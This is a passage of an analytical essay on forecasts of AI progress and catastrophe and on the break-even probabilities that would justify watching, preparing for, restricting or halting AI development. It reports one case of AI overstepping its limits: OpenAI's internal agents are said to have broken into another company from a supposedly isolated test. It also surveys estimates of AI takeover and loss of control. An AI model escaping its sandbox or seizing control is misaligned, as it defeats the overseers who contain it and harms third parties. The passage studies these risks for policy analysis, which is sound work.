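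titotal attributes the difference to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just seen, and concludes that estimates of this kind are too uncertain to be informative. This is a serious problem for polls of the public. It is less clear how far it applies to people who spent four months on the question, though a percentage format may well have pushed some of their answers above 1% too.

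### The institute's panel in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, and the forecast was 23%. Its first report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress by 2030. After critics pointed out the difference, *Introducing LEAP* adopted the question's wording. If every panellist were certain that progress would fall between two scenarios and that 23% of the panel would call it rapid, the forecast would be 23% even though nobody expected rapid progress.

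In spring 2026 the panel considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050. The institute's heading shortens this to a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but the probabilities that follow from the two answers are lower:

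- by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%

Multiplying medians this way gives only an approximate result. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. In 2022 they were more sceptical than the experts about capabilities, but they no longer are.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, gives forecasts for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period, which is far short of extinction. If progress is slow and AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

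Neither set of figures is a plain forecast, because each assumes a scenario. A reader who put 25% on the rapid scenario and, to keep things simple, 75% on the slow one would get

25% × 10% + 75% × 2% = 4%

by 2100. The panel also gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That is relevant to anyone designing a tiered response, because about half of the probability lies in worlds where none of the three has used even this measure by then.

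### METR's question about acceleration

Most of these forecasts are about what AI can do or how many people it might kill, and very few are about a singularity-type transition. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided even on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) comes closer. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters about *effective compute*, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, so that doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. They asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023, which would be three times the earlier pace.

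The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. A singularity-type transition would require much faster progress than the threshold in the question, so the figures are roughly an upper limit on the probability they would have given to a transition before 2029. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's progress has doubled. That is below the threshold, but the forecasters would probably give higher probabilities if asked again.

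METR also asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts barely changed theirs, to 20.5%. So the two groups mostly agreed about the loop once they made the same assumption about AI's abilities.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed about the consequences. The events they considered included disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of world energy consumption in one year. For every event, the median superforecaster gave a probability below 0.5% and the median expert gave one above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters cited physical barriers and expected people to intervene. There were only 18 participants, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern suggests that better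 evidence about acceleration would not settle the disagreement about danger.

### The AI Futures Project's model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, bases its dates partly on a computer model of AI research. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. They have revised their forecasts several times since.

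| Revision | Direction | What changed | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Longer | The new model put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the *AI 2027* model did | Less help expected from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Shorter, by about 1.5 years | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 | AI agents completed longer coding tasks sooner than expected |
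| August 2026 | Slightly shorter | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) | New methods based on coding speed and company revenue |
| November 2026 | Much shorter | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The December revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and the April revision comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). An "automated coder" is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes before a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

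Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the August method with a simple calculation. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes coders twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which is what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after one correction, the date is six months earlier, in November 2027.

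Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they apply if governments and companies do not use the upper levels of a tiered response.

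Several methods give similar dates. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to work on, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in staff-reported speedups gives mid-2028, and extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's work that AI has automated gives late 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods start from METR's assessment or Anthropic's own reports. If those sources' figures are too high, most of the dates are too early.

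### What a 4% surprise says about the model

The forecasters calculate that METR's report implies AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In their previous forecasts, published less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

Events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so this does not refute the model by itself. How much it should reduce confidence depends on how well the alternatives would have done. Suppose that somebody was 80% confident in the model, and that the main rival gave a 40% chance to the same observation. Bayes' rule then gives odds of

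(0.8 × 0.04) to (0.2 × 0.4), or 2 to 5,

and confidence in the model falls to 29%.

But METR's figure could be wrong too. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup, from all causes, were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and reasoning training or extra computing power might explain part of that speedup. If there was a 20% chance that METR would report such a high number even when the model was right, confidence in the model would fall only to 67%. The surprise is a good reason to distrust the model's exact dates, but its strength depends on evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

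The surprise also suggests where the model may have gone wrong. In December 2025 the authors forecast later dates than before, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The November report concerns that same speedup. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

They also reran the existing model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This method is sensible if the model is basically sound, but here it relies on a small minority of simulations in which the acceleration came unusually early, and some of them may match METR's number for the wrong reasons. The simple extrapolations, which run from mid-2027 to mid-2028, probably deserve more weight. There is better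 evidence for moving the forecast earlier than for choosing any particular month.

### Estimates from individuals

Several well-known AI safety researchers gave their own estimates in autumn 2026. These estimates refer to different events, though newspapers tend to report them all as the chance of "doom".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

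Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, estimates the risk of takeover, in which people lose the ability to stop a powerful AI system. In September, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November he had given figures, which EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports as a 10% chance of takeover within one year, and nearly 50% within three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would give only 27% over three years. If both figures assume that the companies do nothing more, Christiano must expect the risk to average about 25% a year in the second and third years.

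*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, as giving "maybe 20%" to a broader event, in which AI misalignment prevents people from going about life normally within a year. This could be because they are dead or enslaved, or because of collateral damage such as a major war.

The probability of an AI takeover can be several times the probability of extinction from one. In the discussion under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, Shlegeris put takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Together these give a probability of extinction of 35% × 25% ≈ 9%, although Greenblatt's estimate includes extinction up to 300 years after the takeover.

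The survey covered 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not specify AI as the cause, and respondents did not agree on what disempowerment means. One put extinction below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not be bad. People who consider the risk negligible rarely make a career of working on it or get invited to such a summit, so the results reflect this community's views and are very weak evidence of what experts in general think.

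Low estimates come mostly from superforecasters and other tournament participants, and fewer of them come from famous people. Some critics reject estimating the probability at all. For example, the technology critic Paris Marx calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that helps companies hype their products, as wennerberg reports. Press coverage probably skews toward high estimates, since a researcher who fears a 10% chance of extinction is more newsworthy than one who still thinks it is 0.1%.

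### How accurate the forecasts have been

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, but 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Most strikingly, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

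The forecasters expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was and carbon capture to grow faster than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Over all the questions, the superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as the other group. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but even the median did not outperform a simple rule that extended the current trend.

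The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel has made the same kind of mistake. Late in 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter points out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so chance may have played some part. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of that year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours.

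People who follow AI more closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 forecasters, most of whom expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2030 or soon after. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They did much worse on effects outside the laboratory. They predicted annualised revenue of $16 billion for three leading AI companies, but it reached $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how much the American public would worry about AI. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

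Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that it was mainly AI company leaders who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Events they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to eighteen. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which many people had considered extreme. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

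There is a fairly strong case for moving mainstream forecasts of AI capabilities earlier, but the same correction doesn't automatically apply to forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. This is unsurprising, because predicting a catastrophe means guessing how AI systems that do not exist yet will behave and how people will respond, whereas predicting a benchmark score is mostly a matter of reading a trend correctly.

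However, the panel's experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is about five times as likely if progress is rapid. Anyone who accepts their figures and has underestimated the chance of rapid progress has therefore indirectly underestimated the danger too. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of the rapid scenario from 25% to 50% raises the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 6%, which is still far below Christiano's figure.

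### The estimates side by side

The rows below are not directly comparable, even within one group, because the events, periods and conditions differ. Group figures are medians unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Kind | Event | Period and condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition | AI progress at three times its 2018–2024 pace for two years | Before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* |
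| Transition | Superhuman AI researcher | In 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | "Likely" | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Transition | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 |
| Transition | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | By 2050 | About 40% (calculated from experts' medians) | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 |
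| Transition | Machines outperform humans at every task | By 2047 | 50% (combined forecast) | Sandkühler and colleagues, 2023 survey |
| Catastrophe | AI takeover | Within one year | 10% | Christiano, in EconoTimes |
| Catastrophe | AI takeover | Within three years, if companies take no proactive steps | Nearly 50% | Christiano, in EconoTimes |
| Catastrophe | AI misalignment ends normal life | Within one year | "Maybe 20%" | Shlegeris, in wennerberg |
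| Catastrophe | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% | Hubinger, in Tom's Hardware |
| Catastrophe | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 |
| Catastrophe | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 |
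| Catastrophe | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) | 2022 tournament, in titotal |
| Catastrophe | AI causes extinction or severe permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 5% (mean 16.2%) | 2023 survey, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Catastrophe | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause unspecified | Before 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) | *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* |

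## How high the probability must be to justify each level of response

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure against AI catastrophe is justified if the probability of catastrophe is above the measure's *break-even probability*, the point at which its expected benefit equals its cost. A government therefore does not need to know whether the probability is 2% or 10% if it would take the same measures either way. The break-even probability is thousands of times higher for some measures than for others.

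### The break-even rule

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p if nobody adopts a certain measure, and that it would cost the world a loss L. The measure costs C and removes a share s of the risk. It therefore lowers the probability by p × s, which is worth p × s × L on average. The measure pays if this is more than C, or in other words if

p > C ÷ (s × L).

The inputs to this formula are easy to get wrong. The probability p is the chance of a catastrophe, not of a transition. The probability and the cost must cover the same period. The share s is an average over all possible outcomes, so a measure that is equally likely to remove 60% of the risk or none of it has an s of 30%.

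In a framework with several levels, C and s must also be measured as increases over the level below. A halt could easily be better than doing nothing and still be a mistake, because restrictions might remove much of the same risk while giving up far less.

### The four levels, worked through

The table applies the rule to the four-level example, with costs in years of world output. The world produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so 0.00001 years is a little over $1 billion. The catastrophe costs 20 years of output. Each level's cost and share are the amounts it adds to the level below.

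| Level | Direct cost (years) | Share of the original risk removed | Break-even on direct cost alone | Forgone benefits of AI (years) | Break-even with forgone benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0.00001 | 1% | 0.005% | 0 | 0.005% |
| Prepare | 0.001 | 5% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| Restrict | 0.01 | 15% | 0.33% | 0.2 | 7% |
| Halt | 0.03 | 30% | 0.5% | 1 | 17% |

For the halt, the two calculations are

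0.03 ÷ (30% × 20) = 0.5% and 1.03 ÷ (30% × 20) ≈ 17%.

The inputs are illustrative, so the results are not estimates. The cost of watching is a plausible size, though. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the government's AI standards centre at least $84 million a year, and the table's figure would cover that for more than ten years.

Comparing a halt only with doing nothing, and not with the level below it, can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the probability is 15%. All four levels together cost 1.24 years of output and remove 51% of the risk, which is worth 1.53 years, so a halt has a net gain of 0.29 years over doing nothing. Stopping at "restrict" costs 0.21 years and is worth 0.63 years, a larger net gain of 0.42 years.

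The most important input for the upper levels is the value of the AI benefits that people would have to give up or wait for. Raising it from nothing to one year of output makes the break-even probability for a halt 34 times as high. Halving the share of the risk that a halt removes only doubles that probability, and doubling the loss halves it.

The lower levels require giving up almost nothing, so people who disagree completely about AI's potential benefits can still agree to watch and prepare. Even the median superforecaster's 2022 extinction estimate of 0.38% is above both thresholds. The same forecaster would reject restrictions and a halt if the forgone benefits were as large as in the table.

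### Paying for protection while development continues

Two published calculations ask how much to spend on reducing the risk without stopping AI. They fit the "prepare" level best.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the value that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per capita. Jones also points to COVID-19, when the United States gave up roughly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

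The baseline model has a one-off 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation counts only people who are already alive.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including extinction risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too low or the spending too ineffective to justify even the first dollar.

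This is also a break-even rule. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar buys three dollars' worth of safety in the baseline case, where the extinction risk is 1%, so spending stops being worthwhile once the risk falls below about a third of 1%. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the threshold would rise to 1.7%, and the baseline risk would no longer justify any spending. The 15.8% figure depends on there being something useful to buy on that scale.

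Jones values an average American's remaining life at about 180 years of consumption. If we apply that value to everyone and ignore the difference between consumption and output, the 20-year loss in the table corresponds to a catastrophe that kills about one person in nine. Extinction would be a 180-year loss, and the break-even probability of extinction for the halt would be 1.9% instead of 17%.

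Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply cost-benefit analysis to a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction as follows:

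1. The catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across the population, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7% a year brings it down to $646 billion.

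The programme passes a cost-benefit test even if only the benefits to Americans alive today are counted, which come to about $517 billion. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

Their method avoids having to estimate the original risk, because it uses only the number of percentage points by which the programme would reduce it. But the figure of 0.1 points is a judgement, which they defend by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

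AI safety and governance account for only about $10 billion of the budget. With the same values, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000. If it removed 5% of the AI risk, as preparing does in the table, the break-even probability would be 0.03%.

Preparation may also reduce the risk that a political backlash against AI leads to poorly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres. Neither calculation includes this benefit, but it is part of why IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* supports some preparatory action despite substantial uncertainty.

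### What a delay would cost

The case against a halt depends mostly on the benefits of AI that people would miss during it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an extreme version of the choice. Society can use an AI technology that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everybody, or it can refuse it permanently.

With a moderate degree of risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), Jones's formula makes the future without AI worth about 325 years of present consumption per person, and the future with successful AI about 342. Refusing AI gives up 17 of those years for certain, and an AI catastrophe would lose all 342. Refusal removes the whole AI risk, so s is 1 and the break-even rule gives

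17 ÷ 342 ≈ 4.9%,

which is Jones's result. The model accepts any risk below this and rejects any risk above it.

The gain from growth is small because extra consumption adds less and less to the welfare of people who are already rich. Even infinite consumption would raise the total to only 350 years. Longer lives do not lose their value in the same way. If AI also halved the death rate, the total would be 458 years and the acceptable risk would rise to 29%.

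| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

So the answer depends heavily on whether somebody expects AI to deliver mainly wealth or mainly health. It can also change abruptly with the level of risk. In a simpler model, Jones assumes that each year of using AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a fixed chance of extinction. If that chance is 1% a year and risk aversion is 1, society should keep using AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If the annual chance is 2%, it should stop immediately.

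Growiec and Prettner are much more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even if AI raised growth to 30% a year, society should develop it only if the immediate extinction risk is below 0.28%. Their risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 lies between the values for which Jones finds thresholds of 35% and 4.9%, so risk aversion alone can't explain the gap. They also find that if nobody can stop AI, even a 1% risk would justify paying at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid that risk.

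At the other extreme, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds that a risk of up to 97% can be acceptable. Bostrom, a philosopher known for earlier warnings about superintelligence, compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He reasons that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure ageing.

The simplest calculation compares launching now with never launching. People have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Never launching therefore costs 1,360 years of life, a failed launch loses 1,400, and

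1,360 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

If AI extended life by only 20 years, the same calculation would give 20 ÷ 60, or 33%. The calculation counts only years of life for people alive today.

The 97% figure is arithmetically correct, but it applies to abolishing AI, a choice hardly any government faces, since most proposals would only delay it. The tables of best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are more useful. If the risk at launch starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If research halves the risk each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. At a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years with the slower research and 3.9 years with the faster. A starting risk of 1% justifies no delay unless safety research is extraordinarily fast. These results give more support to a well-timed pause than the 97% figure suggests.

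They probably also understate how long to wait. In the model, everybody has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 1 person in 130 a year. A short delay is therefore only about a third as deadly as in the model.

Bostrom prefers to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause before full deployment, because researchers learn more from studying the real system than from studying its predecessors. This is sensible if the danger begins at deployment, but less reassuring if a system can do serious harm while still inside the company. OpenAI's internal agents have already broken into another company from a test that was supposed to be isolated.

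Critics worry about how people will use Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. A commenter in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thread on LessWrong called the calculation technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people are one part of a fuller moral view. He also says the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

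Existing people's interests still set a serious price on long delays. The AI Futures Project wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If it would otherwise arrive in 2028 and immediately prevent every death, the delay would cost about 745 million lives, or 9% of the world's population. On that count, the delay has to lower the chance of extinction by at least 9 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could not justify it even if it removed the whole risk, while someone at 50% would need it to remove only about a fifth. (The real price would be lower, because no technology could save everyone at once and many of those who die are already old.)

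The rule can also be used to work out what values a policy implies. At the "restrict" level, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government might require each company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. If the catastrophe is counted as a loss of 20 years of world output, a 1% risk is an expected loss of about ten weeks of output. A government that allows a company to run that risk every month implies that the month's progress is worth at least as much, or that stopping the company would also be dangerous, perhaps because a foreign rival would overtake it. Three companies that used their full allowance would together create a 30% risk within a year, so the cap is not cautious, though it may make sense as a limit on a danger that might otherwise be far greater.

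### When nobody knows how well a measure works

The share of the risk that a measure removes is probably the least well-supported number in all these calculations. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Gan therefore uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that outside risk assessors and government caps would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, which would remove 47% of the risk.

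Other policies look even better on similar assumptions. In Gan's model, a laboratory can spend a year on safety research and then resume development with most of its computing power still on safety. This leaves a risk of 8% and reduces the value that customers would get from AI services over five years by 13%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a two-year pause that all sides respect. The pause lowers the risk from 80% to 6.7% if the transition would take 18 months at full speed, and from 87% to 26% if it would take 36 months.

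These figures depend on assumptions, and Gan says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. If a halt removed 90% of the risk, its break-even probability in the table would drop from 17% to about 6%. If a halt removed less than about 5% of the risk, no probability would justify it.

Two laws that both stop the training of more advanced models could have very different effects on the risk, depending on how they redirect computing power. In Gan's model, a pause that gives all the computing power to customers halves the speed of safety learning, while one that moves the research computers to safety work more than doubles it.

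A measure can also make a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do this. The work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Better chips and algorithms might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. A pause that came too early might seem pointless afterwards and make people unwilling to try again.

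To include such effects, s has to be a net figure. Suppose that a halt has a 75% chance of working, in which case it removes 30% of the risk, and a 25% chance of backfiring and increasing the risk by half. The net share is

75% × 30% − 25% × 50% = 10%,

and the break-even probability rises from 17% to about 52%. This is a strong reason to work on enforcement and verification before anyone needs a halt, since good preparation lowers the probability at which the halt becomes worthwhile.

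### Whose costs and whose benefits

The rule adds up harms and benefits as though they all fell on the same person. Delay is worst for people who are old or seriously ill, because they may not live to see the cures, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for safer AI. Bostrom and Jones both expect poorer people to accept more risk than richer ones, since they have more to gain from a rise in living standards. No single break-even probability is right for all of these people, and a government that picks one is also deciding whose interests count for more.

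A measure can be worthwhile for the world at a probability too low to justify it for one country or company. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. An AI company that stops voluntarily is in a worse position still, because it loses revenue while nearly all of the added safety goes to other people. Its break-even probability can therefore be far above the world's.

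The hardest disagreement is over how much weight to give people who do not exist yet. If Jones counts just one future generation the size of the present population, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If the loss in the table were a thousand times larger because it included many generations, a halt would break even at a probability of 0.017% instead of 17%. If the loss had no upper limit, the threshold would fall to zero, which raises other problems.

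Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should not base policy on the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. That premise could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, and voters would reject it. They recommend basing policy on what present citizens would pay for their own safety, and argue that this would achieve almost as much.

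Greater concern for the future can favour less caution in these models. Jones considers AI that brings infinite consumption and also halves the death rate. At a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable extinction risk is 30% with ordinary discounting of the future but 91% with almost none, because all the later generations would live longer too. This result assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever. A temporary halt would postpone the longer lives by only a few years, so distant generations would lose very little compared with what they would lose through extinction. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that, if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes human survival more likely.

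## Very small probabilities and very large losses

The break-even probability of a measure falls as the loss it might prevent grows. If a catastrophe would wipe out an enormous number of future lives, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it can outweigh the cost of a halt. Few people accept that conclusion, although each step towards it looks like ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which the slightest chance of an eternity in heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor have made this comparison about AI risk.

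### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to use magic the next day to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth about one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. On average, Pascal would receive

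1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion = 100 days

for the price of one. He can't find a flaw in the mathematics and gives up the wallet.

Pascal's best defence is that bigger promises are harder to believe. If the probability of being paid falls faster than the prize grows, a bigger promise is worth less. This works against an offer of cash, because the mugger probably doesn't have a huge sum of money. But once Pascal grants some chance that the mugger has unlimited powers and keeps promises, the mugger can name a prize large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts.

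In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint. The argument relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action affects the whole future of humanity, rather than on magic.

Philosophers call the underlying view *fanaticism*. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson) defines it as the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is so large that having that chance of it is better than the sure benefit. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also states the view for disasters: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. The claim about disasters is the one that could justify drastic policies against AI.

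### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) starts with someone who is certain to live one more happy year. The devil offers to swap this for a 99.9% chance of ten happy years. That seems a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person dies that night after making 50,000 such trades, which left less than one chance in 10^21 of living 10^50,000 happy years.

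There are only three possible responses. One can accept the final ticket, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). One can refuse one of the trades, and so hold that no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability. Or one can deny that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with the first two and mostly leave the third to others.

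Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, although it means spending $2,000 on highly speculative physics research when the same money would certainly save a child from malaria. Even Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

One of Wilkinson's main arguments concerns events that nobody can change. Kosonen, in *Tiny probabilities of great value*, gives a simpler version, which works like this with small numbers:

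1. A rescuer can save one person for certain, or take a 1% chance of saving 101.
2. A distant planet has between 0 and 99 happy inhabitants, and each number is equally likely. The gamble pays off only if the planet is empty.
3. If the rescuer plays safe, the total number of lives is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100.
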